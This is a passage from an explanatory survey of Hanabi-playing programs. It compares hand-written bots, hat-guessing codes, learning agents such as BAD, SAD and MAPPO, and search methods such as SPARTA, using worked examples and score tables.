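Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are playing, with the blue stack at 4 and the green stack at 1. Everyone knows that one of Ben's cards is either the blue 5 or the green 5. Ben sees the green 5 in Cara's hand, so his card must be the blue 5, which he can play. But Cara can't see her own green 5, so she doesn't know that Ben has worked this out. If he keeps the card, she may waste a hint on it. SmartBot can play such a card before that happens, and it can discard useless cards by the same reasoning.

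SmartBot also has a setting that allows risky plays that might lose a life. Taking these risks leads to more perfect games at every team size, but it lowers the average score with three or more players and raises it with two. Bard and colleagues switched the setting on only for two players, so SmartBot could have had more perfect games in their larger teams.

FireFlower, by David Wu, follows conventions that an H-Group player would partly recognise. Its hints usually mean "play this card", but a hint about the oldest unprotected card usually protects it. A player can also build on a hint before acting on it. If Ana hints red to Ben to get him to play a red 2, he can first hint red to Ana to mark her red 3, and she will play it after he plays his 2. When FireFlower discards a card that everyone knows is playable, its partner can infer that they hold another copy, and may play it without having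 received a hint about it.

FireFlower chooses its moves by looking two steps ahead. For each possible move, it estimates how likely the partner is to make each reply, gives each resulting position a value and takes the average, weighted by likelihood. Suppose a hint has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a position worth 20 and a 20 per cent chance of leading to one worth 15. The hint is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 19, so FireFlower chooses it over a discard worth 18.

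These values also depend on what the partner believes. If earlier moves suggest that a card in the partner's hand is playable, FireFlower rates the position much higher when the card really is playable than when it isn't.

### A code from a puzzle about hats

*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox and colleagues, 2015) bases its Hanabi strategies on a puzzle. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, in turn. If they guess at random, an average of 2.5 will be right, but a simple plan guarantees four correct guesses. The first person says "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" if she sees an even number. Each of the others can see three of the four hats she counted, so they can use her answer to work out the colour of their own.

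In Hanabi, each hand takes the place of a hat. The simpler of Cox and colleagues' two strategies, which Bard and colleagues call HatBot, gives each hand a number from 0 to 7 that stands for a recommended action. The player giving the hint adds up her teammates' numbers, divides by 8 and sends the remainder. The table shows the code when Ana gives the hint and Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve follow in that order. Card 1 is the oldest in a hand and card 4 the newest.

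| Number | As a recommendation | As a hint from Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play card 1 | Any rank hint to Ben |
| 1 | Play card 2 | Any rank hint to Cara |
| 2 | Play card 3 | Any rank hint to Dan |
| 3 | Play card 4 | Any rank hint to Eve |
| 4 | Discard card 1 | Any colour hint to Ben |
| 5 | Discard card 2 | Any colour hint to Cara |
| 6 | Discard card 3 | Any colour hint to Dan |
| 7 | Discard card 4 | Any colour hint to Eve |

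Fixed rules determine the recommendation for each hand. A playable 5 comes first, then the playable card with the lowest rank. If nothing is playable, the rules recommend discarding a card that the stacks already contain or, if there is none, the highest-ranked card that isn't the last remaining copy. Ties go to the older card.

### One hint in numbers

The red stack is at 2, yellow and green are at 1, blue is at 3 and white is empty. The team has one token left, has lost no lives and hasn't discarded anything. Ana sees these hands, listed from oldest card to newest:

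| Player | Hand | Recommendation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | green 4, yellow 2, red 5, white 3 | Play the yellow 2 | 1 |
| Cara | white 4, blue 2, yellow 5, red 4 | Discard the blue 2 | 5 |
| Dan | yellow 3, green 3, white 1, blue 4 | Play the white 1 | 2 |
| Eve | white 4, green 5, yellow 4, white 3 | Discard the white 4 | 4 |

The total is 1 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so Ana gives Ben a colour hint. She can name any colour in his hand, because the code uses only the type of hint and who receives it.

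Each teammate now subtracts the numbers of the three hands they can see from 4, and adds 8 until the result is between 0 and 7.

| Player | Numbers they see | Subtraction | Their own number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 4 − 11 = −7 | 1: play card 2 |
| Cara | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 4 − 7 = −3 | 5: discard card 2 |
| Dan | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 2: play card 3 |
| Eve | 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 4: discard card 1 |

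Ben plays his yellow 2. The team has no tokens, so Cara discards her blue 2 and regains one. Dan plays his white 1. Eve would discard only if the team had no tokens, so she uses the one Cara regained to give the next hint. Ana's single hint has led to two plays and a discard that made another hint possible, and nobody had to consider why Ana chose that hint.

The code has a weakness when two players hold the same playable card. If Dan also had a yellow 2 and no playable card of lower rank, Ana would have to recommend the yellow 2 to both Dan and Ben. She can't adjust Dan's number for Ben's hand, because Ben doesn't know his own cards and couldn't work out the adjusted number. Dan would play his yellow 2 after Ben's, and the team would lose a life.

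To limit the damage, if one card has been played since a recommendation, players follow it only if the team has lost fewer than two lives. If two cards have been played since, they ignore it. Cox and colleagues report that their simulated teams often lost two lives but never a third. Across a million five-player games with copies of itself, the strategy averaged 23.00 under strict scoring and had a perfect score in 16 per cent of them.

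### Sending facts instead of recommendations

In the stronger strategy by Cox and colleagues, the information strategy, each teammate's number describes one card in that teammate's hand. For every card, the players keep a table of the 25 possible combinations of colour and rank, and cross out those that common knowledge excludes. The next hint describes the card in each hand that seems most likely to be playable. Everyone uses the same public information to find these cards, so they all agree on which ones the hint describes.

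Cox and colleagues give the example of a card with 16 possible identities. All the 1s are already useless, and the eight numbers have these meanings:

| Number | What the player learns about the card |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is a green, red or white 1, so it is useless |
| 1 | Blue 2 |
| 2 | Green 2 |
| 3 | Red 2 |
| 4 | Blue 3 |
| 5 | Green 3 |
| 6 | White 3 |
| 7 | It is one of seven possible 4s and 5s |

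Six of the eight numbers identify the card completely. If the player receives a 7, a second hint about the card will identify it, because eight numbers can distinguish seven possibilities.

This greatly eases the shortage of hints, because one hint can reveal the colour and rank of a card in each of four hands.

Across a million five-player games under strict scoring, players who all used the information strategy averaged 24.68 points. They got a perfect score in 76 per cent of the games and never lost a life. Cox and colleagues also simulated cheats who looked at their own cards but otherwise chose their moves in the same way. The cheats averaged 24.87 points and got a perfect score in 91 per cent of games. Not seeing their own cards therefore lowered the honest players' average by only 0.19 points.

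### Why the codes need several players

Cox and colleagues wondered whether an honest strategy could beat their cheats' average of 24.87. Jeff Wu's WTFWThat, a bot based on the information strategy, has beaten it in five-player games. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), an article by SmartBot's developer, explains how Wu got more information out of each hint.

Cox and colleagues use two signals per teammate, a colour hint and a rank hint. Wu also uses whether the hint includes a particular card, such as the leftmost. This always gives at least three signals: a colour hint that includes the card, a rank hint that includes it, and a hint that leaves it out. The third is possible because a hand has at least four cards and the deck has at most three copies of any card, so another card in the hand must differ from the chosen one. If everyone knows that the hand contains both another colour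 and another rank, hints that leave the card out can also differ by type, which makes four signals.

The number of signals grows with the number of teammates. The table also gives the largest number of hints that a perfect game allows.

| Players | Signals available | Teammates who each learn a number | Most hints in a perfect game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 4 | 1 | 29 |
| 3 | 6 to 8 | 2 | 25 |
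| 4 | 9 to 12 | 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 to 16 | 4 | 22 |

A five-player team can give only 22 hints, but each hint gives a number to all four partners, for a total of 88 numbers with at least 12 possible values each. A two-player team can give 29 hints, which provide only 29 numbers with three or four possible values each. With only one partner, Ana has nothing to add up, and the code does little more than sort her hints into a few types.

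WTFWThat also chooses what each number means to suit the player's situation. If a player doesn't know of a playable card in their hand, it first asks which of their cards can be played. Three yes-or-no questions have eight (2 × 2 × 2) possible combinations of answers, so nine signals are enough to cover them. Otherwise, WTFWThat uses the numbers to identify cards, much as in the example of the 16 possibilities. Everyone can work out the questions from common knowledge and also learns the answers meant for the other teammates.

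Human-style conventions work less well in larger teams, because a hint is mainly a message to one teammate and there are fewer hints to share among more people. This may be partly why SmartBot does worse with five players than with two.

### Scores with copies of themselves

Bard and colleagues compared the four bots in 2019. The table shows average scores in self-play under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

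| Bot | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

In two-player games, FireFlower has far more perfect games than SmartBot but a lower average. Its creator designed it to win, meaning to score all 25 points, and cared less about the average. Based on the table, FireFlower averages about 19.9 points in its imperfect games, compared with 22.1 for SmartBot. FireFlower probably loses its third life in some games and scores zero.

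WTFWThat has since improved. Wu's project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, gives averages of 22.52, 24.79, 24.94 and 24.92 for two to five players over 20,000 self-play games per team size. Its share of perfect games rose to 12.6 per cent with two players, still far below FireFlower's, and reached 95.1 per cent with four. According to Wu, the bot held the best results from March 2016 until December 2019, when researchers at Facebook overtook it by adding search. The 2019 comparison supports this for three or more players, but SmartBot and FireFlower were both better with two.

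These results leave little room for improvement in larger teams. Wu's cheating program, whose players know their own cards, gets a perfect score in 97.8 per cent of four-player games, only 2.7 percentage points more than WTFWThat. Some of the remaining shuffles may be impossible to win, though a better cheating program might win a few of them. With two players, the cheating program gets a perfect score in 88.4 per cent of games, so the hat code's low scores there are mostly not due to the shuffle.

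Bouzy combined a hat code with search in 2017. His slides from that year describe a program that looks one move ahead and works with two to five players. Bard and colleagues report that it averaged 24.92 in five-player self-play and got a perfect score in 92 per cent of games, but under a relaxed rule that let players name colours and ranks missing from a hand.

That rule greatly helps a hat code, because a player can then name any of five colours and five ranks to each teammate, whatever cards that teammate holds. With four teammates this makes 40 possible signals, compared with 12 to 16 in Wu's scheme. WTFWThat later reached the same average using only hints that point to at least one card. Neither source states how lost games count towards these averages, so they may not be exactly comparable.

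### When a partner doesn't know the code

All these scores depend on partners who follow the same program. In the five-player example, suppose Ana doesn't know the code but her teammates do. She wants Ben to play his yellow 2, so she tells him which of his cards is a 2. Her teammates read this hint as the number 0. Ben subtracts 11 and adds 16 to get 5, so he discards the yellow 2. Cara subtracts 7 and adds 8 to get 1, so she plays her useless blue 2 and the team loses a life.

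The code also fails if Ana uses it but Ben doesn't. He may take her colour hint as a request to play the card it points at. She can name any of the four colours in his hand, and three of them would point at a card he can't play yet.

Mistakes can last longer in the information strategy than in HatBot's. The meaning of each hint depends on what earlier hints have revealed, so a player who misreads one may look up the next one in the wrong table. HatBot's numbers depend only on the hands, the stacks and the discards, so one misunderstanding doesn't affect the meaning of later hints.

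SmartBot also assumes that its partners follow its own policy. Suppose a bot expects every hint to mark a playable card, and a partner points out a 4 when no stack has reached 3. The hint rules out every rank except 4, and the convention rules out all the 4s, which leaves no card the bot could be holding. Bard and colleagues found that SmartBot can reach contradictions like this. When they paired it with their actor-critic learning agents, it crashed every time, and after simple repairs it scored zero. They didn't test the other hand-written bots with unfamiliar partners, but assumed the results would be just as bad.

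*HOAD* (Sarmasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested hand-written bots with each other, though not these four. The programs couldn't easily play together, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each one and had the imitators play two-player games under strict scoring. The imitators of Valuebot and Holmesbot, two simpler bots from the same collection as SmartBot, averaged about 18 points together. Both averaged 0.0 with the imitator of Outer, a bot from another collection, although Outer's imitator averaged 14.1 with a copy of itself.

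Some of the imitators were poor copies. Holmesbot's imitator averaged only 14.7 when paired with itself, compared with 20.8 for the original. But it scored well with Valuebot's imitator, so poor copying alone can't explain the scores of zero. Sarmasi and colleagues suggest that bots from the same collection score well together because their programmers reused parts of the code.

People could learn some of these codes. Cox and colleagues think a group could use their recommendation strategy after a little practice. Bard and colleagues agree that people could learn it, but consider the information strategy impractical for them because of the bookkeeping. Players may not want to use such codes, though. Will, a player who blogs about Hanabi, writes that even people who like conventions usually frown on hat-guessing as "too strong", because it reduces the game to mathematics. FireFlower avoids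 hat codes in favour of conventions that might let it play more naturally with people.

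## How did learning agents come to signal through their moves?

Learning agents have to develop shared signaling conventions through play, whereas hand-written bots get theirs from a programmer. A move informs a partner only if the partner can tell which situations lead to it, and this is harder during training because agents make some moves at random.

### How random moves blur a signal

In an invented game, Ben holds a single card, which is a red 1 with a probability of 25 per cent and otherwise a red 4. Both players know these odds and know that only the 1 is playable. Ana sees the card and can either hint that it is red, which Ben already knows, or discard. If she has learned to always hint when the card is the 1 and discard when it is the 4, a hint makes Ben certain that he holds the 1.

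During training, however, Ana also has to try things out. If she picks her move at random on 20 per cent of her turns, she makes the move she prefers with a probability of 0.9 and the other one with a probability of 0.1. When Ben sees a hint, Bayes' rule gives:

P(red 1 | hint) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

If Ben trusts the hint, he now has a one in four chance of losing a life, even though Ana's rule is perfectly clear. Hu and Foerster derive the general result that when Ana sometimes moves at random, part of what Ben believed before her move always stays unchanged, and if she moves entirely at random, he learns nothing.

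A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 moves to choose from, so she is less likely to make any particular one by accident. Random moves still make precise signals less reliable, because those signals refer to rare situations. If Ana reserves a move for a situation that comes up once in 100 turns, and plays at random one turn in ten, a partner who sees the move can be only about 65 per cent sure of what it means.

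Bard and colleagues phased out their Rainbow agent's random moves over the first 1,000 training steps. This kept the agent's moves readable but left little time for deliberate experiments.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the random experiments but let every player know about them. Their agent, BAD, repeats the same steps each turn.

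The method starts from the public belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden cards that follows from common knowledge alone. It gives the odds that an onlooker should assign to every card in both hands after seeing the stacks, the discard pile and all the hints, but nobody's hand. Ana and Ben can each calculate it and get the same result, even though each also sees the other's cards. Without this shared reference point, Ana would have to estimate what Ben believes, what he believes about her beliefs, and so on.

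The onlooker then plans Ana's turn. He can't see Ben's hand, so he assigns a move to every hand that Ben might have. Ana looks at Ben's actual hand and makes the move that the plan assigns to it. The onlooker is imaginary. Each copy of the agent computes his plan with the same neural network, so both players know it.

After Ana's move, both players update the public belief. They rule out every hand for which the plan assigned a different move, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining hands so that they add up to one.

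In the invented game, suppose the plan is to hint for the red 1 and discard for the red 4. Ana hints. The plan leads to a hint with certainty if the card is the 1 and never if it is the 4, so:

P(red 1 | hint) = (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0) = 1.

Other plans give the same hint a different meaning:

| Plan for Ana's turn | Probability of the red 1 after a hint | Probability of the red 1 after a discard |
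|---|---|---|
| Hint for the 1, discard for the 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Discard for the 1, hint for the 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Hint for both | 25% | Ana never discards |

BAD explores by picking a random plan instead of a random move. The two copies share the same random numbers before the game, so they always pick the same plan, and exploring doesn't make their moves harder to interpret. If they pick the second plan in the table, Ben knows this and can infer from Ana's hint that he holds the 4.

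This also helps in the earlier example, when Ana tries out a colour hint for Ben's oldest card. With BAD, Ben would know which hands lead to a colour hint and which to a rank hint, and he could use this in his next plan.

### Keeping the belief manageable

The invented game has two possible hands. At the start of a two-player game of Hanabi, the two hands together have about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations, far too many to list on every turn. BAD therefore keeps a separate list of probabilities for each card, which takes only 250 numbers for ten cards with 25 possible identities each.

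This treats the cards as independent, which they are not. The deck has only one blue 5, so if Ben's newest card is probably the blue 5, his other cards probably aren't. BAD corrects for this by going through the cards repeatedly and, for each one, subtracting the copies that the other cards probably account for from the number available. If one card has a 90 per cent chance of being the blue 5, only 0.1 of a blue 5 is left for each of the others. After some repetitions, the lists stop changing much.

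To learn from a move, BAD randomly samples complete hands from the current belief and checks which would have led to that move under the plan. It samples 3,000 hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Suppose the plan produces Ana's hint in 60 per cent of the sampled hands where Ben's newest card is a green 1, but in only 10 per cent of those where it is a green 4. The hint then multiplies the odds of the green 1 against the green 4 by six. To keep the calculation stable, BAD also mixes in 1 per cent of a belief based only on hints and card counts, not on the reasons for moves.

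The number of possible plans is as unmanageable as the number of hands, so the network chooses a move for each possible hand separately instead of choosing among complete plans. The shared random numbers then turn these choices into one plan.

### Why BAD has two different averages

BAD plays only two-player games. Foerster and colleagues report that it averages 24.17 in self-play under partial scoring, while Bard and colleagues report 23.92 for the same agent under strict scoring. BAD trained under partial scoring, so it had no reason to treat the third life as especially valuable. Since a lost game can forfeit at most 24 points, the gap between the averages implies that BAD lost at least 1 per cent of its games.

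The table shows two-player self-play results from 2018. The two recurrent agents are comparison agents that Foerster and colleagues trained themselves.

| Agent | Partial average | Strict average | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 23.09 | 22.99 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower | 23.37 | 22.56 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent agent, simple card counts | 23.62 | not reported | 36.5% |
| Recurrent agent, corrected card counts | 23.92 | not reported | 47.5% |
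| BAD | 24.17 | 23.92 | 58.6% |

FireFlower drops by 0.8 points under strict scoring, which confirms that it loses its third life in some of its games.

The recurrent agents can remember earlier moves but must learn what those moves imply. The first receives a belief about each card based on hints and card counts, and the second receives the same belief corrected for dependencies between cards. That correction raised the score by 0.3 points, slightly more than the 0.26 points between the second agent and BAD. Tracking the literal information more accurately therefore helped about as much as reasoning about moves did. The comparison with BAD isn't clean either, because its network has a different design and no memory apart from the public belief.

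Foerster and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about the real cards remained in BAD's beliefs as it played. They estimate that players got roughly 40 per cent of their information from conventions and the rest from the literal content of hints and card counting.

The agents needed a lot of training. BAD trained for 16.3 billion steps in a population of 30 agents, in which weaker agents periodically copied the networks of stronger ones. The recurrent agents each trained for more than 20 billion steps.

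### What a red hint came to mean

In one of BAD's conventions, a red or yellow hint means that the partner should play their newest card, whichever cards the hint points at. In BAD's games, the partner played their newest card next after more than 80 per cent of such hints.

Suppose no cards have been played and Ben holds, from oldest to newest, a red 4, a white 3, a blue 5, a yellow 2 and a green 1. Ana hints red. Taken literally, the hint means that Ben's oldest card is red and the others are not, which doesn't identify a playable card. Under the convention, he plays his newest card, the green 1. Ana could have hinted yellow with the same effect. The convention is useful because players usually know least about their newest card, and one hint token is enough to get it played. A partner who doesn't know the convention might try to play the red 4 instead.

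All of the best agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours in this way. BAD used the other colours for different purposes. A white or blue hint led the partner to discard the newest card in over 25 per cent of cases.

David Wu, who created FireFlower, looked through some of BAD's games and found more such signals. BAD normally discards its newest card first, as players of Referential Sieve do. A green hint that doesn't point at the newest card seems to mean that the newest card is dangerous to discard, and in the cases Wu remembered, it was always a 5. The agents protect dangerous cards so reliably that the partner can infer from almost any other move that the newest card is not dangerous, unless the partner has an obviously safe discard elsewhere.

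Some of the messages had no immediate use. In one game, a discard implied that one card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although this didn't matter for the next few turns. Presumably the plan assigned a different move to nearly every hand in which that card had another colour. Wu considered such messages the least human part of BAD's play, but found most of its hints sensible and thought people could explain them. He also found mistakes late in the game. In a nearly won position, one player gave a pointless hint that misled its partner into discarding a useful 4. Wu had seen only a small sample, and Foerster and colleagues present his comments as anecdotal.

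Agents can also develop conventions without a public belief, as the actor-critic agents of Bard and colleagues did. One of these agents used colour hints to suggest a discard. After receiving one, it discarded its second-newest card 37 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent of its turns overall. Its rank hints had other meanings. After a hint about 1s, it played its newest card 64 per cent of the time, and after a hint about 4s or 5s, it played its second-newest card 55 per cent of the time.

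### The Simplified Action Decoder

BAD has to calculate the public belief explicitly, taking into account how many copies of each card the deck contains. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), introduced in 2019, does not need this calculation to keep random exploration from obscuring the signals in agents' moves.

An agent that explores at random still has a preferred move, the one it expects to earn the most points. In training, SAD shows partners both the move the agent made and the one it preferred. In the invented game, Ana might prefer to hint but discard because of random exploration. The discard still counts, but on his next turn Ben's network also receives her preference for a hint. Ben can connect this preference with the red 1, and the random discard no longer confuses him.

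This would be cheating in a real game, since Ana would be telling Ben something outside the rules. But after training, the agent stops making random moves and always makes the move it prefers. Ben's network can then use that move, which everyone has seen, as the extra input, so the players don't have to pass any additional information.

SAD uses a recurrent network that has to learn what to remember and what to conclude from it, rather than a list of probabilities for what moves imply, though its input includes the simple belief from the BAD experiments, which is based on hints and card counts. To help the network interpret its partner's moves, Hu and Foerster also tested an auxiliary task, an extra exercise that has no direct effect on play. For each of its own cards, the agent predicts whether the card is playable, discardable or neither for certain. The training program corrects these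 predictions using the real cards.

The SAD paper first tests the method on a small game from the BAD paper. Two players each receive one of two cards, and the first player chooses one of three moves. The second player sees that move and their own card, but not the first player's card, and then chooses a move. The players can always earn 8 points without communicating, or 10 if the first player's move reveals their card. A simple learning agent averaged about 9.5 points, and 9.97 when it also received the partner's preferred move. The two versions differed only in this input, which is SAD's central idea, so the improvement here clearly comes from it.

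### Which part raised the scores?

The answer is less clear in Hanabi because Hu and Foerster changed several things at once. Their simplest comparison agent uses independent Q-learning, in which each player separately estimates how many points each possible move will bring. The second uses value decomposition, which treats the team's expected score as the sum of one estimate per player and trains these estimates together. SAD adds the preferred move to value decomposition.

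Hu and Foerster trained every version 13 times for each team size. The table shows the best run's average score over 100,000 games of self-play under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Agent (2019) | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 (50.5%) | 23.69 (40.3%) | 22.76 (19.4%) | 21.29 (4.9%) |
| Value decomposition | 23.96 (50.3%) | 23.99 (50.4%) | 23.79 (38.9%) | 21.80 (5.0%) |
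| SAD | 24.01 (52.4%) | 23.93 (48.1%) | 23.81 (41.5%) | 23.01 (13.9%) |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.08 (56.1%) | 23.81 (49.7%) | 23.47 (33.9%) | 22.25 (7.3%) |

Even the simplest of these agents scored far higher than the actor-critic agent of Bard and colleagues. With five players, the best average score was 16.80 for the actor-critic agent, 21.29 for independent Q-learning, 21.80 for value decomposition and 23.01 for SAD. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better general learning set-up, and about a fifth from SAD's method of showing partners the preferred move.

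The auxiliary task helped two-player teams but lowered the average score of larger ones. Hu and Foerster don't explain why. With the task, two-player SAD beat BAD's average of 23.92 under strict scoring, although BAD had more perfect games. Hu and Foerster suggest that BAD had more perfect games because it trained under partial scoring, where an agent can take more risks.

Best runs can be lucky, so the averages over all 13 runs are a fairer test of SAD. Hu and Foerster report that SAD is significantly better than both comparison agents with two, four and five players, in average score, perfect games or both. The evidence that it beats value decomposition, one of those agents, looks weaker than that. SAD averages 23.87 against 23.83 with two players, and 23.27 against 23.03 with four. Going by the published standard errors, these gaps and the corresponding gaps in perfect games are all less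 than twice their own standard error. SAD's advantage is clear only with five players, where it averages 22.06 against 21.18. With three players, value decomposition does just as well as SAD.

Training took 72 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors. The machine ran 6,400 games at a time, and the agents played billions of turns. In games with three to five players, the agents were still improving when training ended, so these scores may understate what the method can do.

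### Learning without the extra input

A later result makes SAD's special input look less necessary. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) trained Hanabi agents without telling them which move a partner would have preferred. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy in small, limited steps. Their main version, MAPPO, adds a second network that receives information hidden from the player and estimates the expected score. This network is used only during training.

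The table compares self-play averages over all training runs, which Yu and colleagues set beside the strict scores of Hu and Foerster.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value decomposition (2019) | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| SAD (2019) | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |
| MAPPO (2021) | 23.89 | 23.77 | 23.57 | 23.04 |

MAPPO matches SAD in small teams and scores a full point higher with five players, though some of its averages may come from as few as three runs. When Yu and colleagues removed the second network's view of hidden information, the average was still 24.00 with two players but fell to 20.75 with five. How accurately the agent can judge its moves during training seems to matter a good deal in larger teams.

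PPO draws its moves from the policy's own probabilities, so the randomness can fade as the agent becomes more certain, which may be why its signals remain readable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the actor-critic agent of Bard and colleagues chose its training moves in a similar way and often got stuck.

None of these agents came close to the hat codes in larger teams. With five players, the best SAD run scored perfectly in 14 per cent of its games, compared with 91.5 per cent for WTFWThat. Hu and Foerster suggest this is partly because SAD doesn't deliberately explore different conventions. It makes the current convention easier to read, but an agent that has settled on "red means play your newest card" would have to change many moves together to reach something like a hat code.

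Learning agents have since narrowed the gap with hand-written programs but not closed it. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) combined newer self-play training with search by every player during play. Their agent, Ataraxos, gets a perfect score in 77.5 per cent of games with two players, 89.9 per cent with three, 88.4 per cent with four and 58.1 per cent with five. They call these results a new state of the art for every team size, but they compare them with earlier learning agents. The hand-written program WTFWThat got a perfect score in 87.2 per cent of four-player games and 91.5 per cent of five-player games in the 2019 comparison by Bard and colleagues. Ataraxos is slightly ahead of that version with four players but far behind it with five. Jeff Wu's own figure for a later version of WTFWThat is 95.1 per cent with four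 players, which would put it ahead of Ataraxos there too.

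## How much does search during play add?

Part of Ataraxos's scores comes from search, which means choosing a move during the game by simulating what could follow. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general search method, SPARTA. It starts from a blueprint, a policy the players fix in advance, and tries to improve on it move by move.

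### One player searches

In the simplest version, Ana searches and Ben follows the blueprint. Ana lists every hand she might hold, given the cards she can see and the hints she has received. Because she knows Ben's policy, she can then cross off any hand that would have led him to make a different move from the one he made. She therefore uses the information implicit in his moves as well as the literal content of his hints.

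Ana then tests each legal move in many simulated games. In each game, she draws a hand from her list according to its probability, makes the move, and lets both players follow the blueprint to the end. Her estimate for the move is the average final score.

In an invented example, Ana has three equally likely hands on her list, and Ben discards. With the second hand, the blueprint would have made him give a hint, so only the first and third remain. Her simulations give these averages:

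| Ana's move | With the first hand | With the third hand | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard her oldest card (the blueprint's choice) | 23.0 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| Hint red to Ben | 23.6 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Play her newest card | 24.6 | 21.0 | 22.8 |

The player hints red, which beats the blueprint's choice by half a point. SPARTA departs from the blueprint only when the estimated gain is more than 0.05 points. It saves time by dropping moves that are clearly behind after at least 100 simulations each.

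Ben will interpret the red hint as if the blueprint had chosen it. The simulated Ben does the same, so if the hint would lead him to play the wrong card, its estimate will be low. Ana therefore has to work within the team's conventions even when she departs from the blueprint.

### What the guarantee covers

Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't lower the team's expected score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows:

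V(search) − V(blueprint) ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

Here V is the expected score, T the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of moves to choose from and N the number of simulations per decision. For a game of 70 turns with 20 possible moves, a range of 25 points and 10,000 simulations, the right-hand side is −700. This bound is uninformative, since a team can't lose more than 25 points. Guaranteeing an expected loss of no more than one point would take about 5 billion simulations per decision. The evidence for search with realistic amounts of computing therefore has to come from measured scores.

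The proof also requires that everyone knows the blueprint and that Ben follows it exactly. Lerer and colleagues consider this reasonable for teams of factory robots or for self-driving cars from one company. They leave for future research the case where a partner's policy is only partly known.

### Why it is harder when everyone searches

If Ben searches too, he may make a move that the blueprint would not. Ana, who assumes he follows the blueprint, might then rule out the hand she actually holds. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) let both players search independently with a related method. The team averaged 24.34, compared with 24.48 when only one player searched.

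In SPARTA's version for several searching players, the players agree on both the blueprint and the search procedure, including the random numbers, so each can reproduce the others' searches. But Ana chooses her move after looking at Ben's hand, which he can't see. To interpret the move, he has to repeat her search for every hand he might hold. Five cards with 25 possible identities each give 25⁵ combinations, or almost 10 million, and few can be ruled out at the start. Ana has to do the same work, because later searches depend on what she would have done with each of those hands.

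To limit computation, the players agree on a maximum number of possible hands and wait until the count falls below it before reproducing a partner's search. Suppose Ana searches on the first turn and gives Ben a hint that reduces his possible hands from 10 million to 100,000. If later turns reduce them to 2,000, below the limit, both players go back and reproduce her first search. Until then, Ben follows the blueprint and Ana can keep searching, so at least one player can search at any point.

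The table shows how the limit affects two-player self-play with SmartBot as the blueprint, under strict scoring.

| Most hands to search | Turns with search | Simulations per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only one player searches) | 50% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 180 million | 24.48 |

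The search in the last row uses more than 1,000 times as many simulations as the search in the first and adds 0.27 points. A game takes about two hours on a single core when one player searches and 90 hours when both search with the highest limit. If a game lasts about 60 turns, 90 hours is an average of 1.5 hours per turn on one core, or a little over two minutes on the 40-core machines that Lerer and colleagues used.

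### How much the scores rise

Search improved every blueprint that Lerer and colleagues tried. The table shows two-player self-play averages under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets. When both players search, the limit is 2,000 hands.

| Blueprint (2020) | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
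| CloneBot | 23.32 (40.6%) | 24.37 (64.6%) | – |
| Q-learning agent | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

When one player searches, the hand-written SmartBot outscores SAD without search, which had been the best learning agent. Most of the gain comes from the first player to use search. For SAD, the first adds 0.45 points and the second adds 0.08.

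CloneBot is a neural network trained to imitate SmartBot with one searching player. It keeps about a quarter of the improvement from search without searching during play, and it can serve as a blueprint for another round of search.

Search by one player also helps SAD in larger teams. The average score rises from 23.99 to 24.61 with three players, from 23.81 to 24.49 with four and from 23.01 to 23.91 with five. Five-player SAD with search still gets a perfect score in only 32.9 per cent of its games, far fewer than WTFWThat without search. Search improves SAD's individual moves but doesn't give it a hat code like WTFWThat's.

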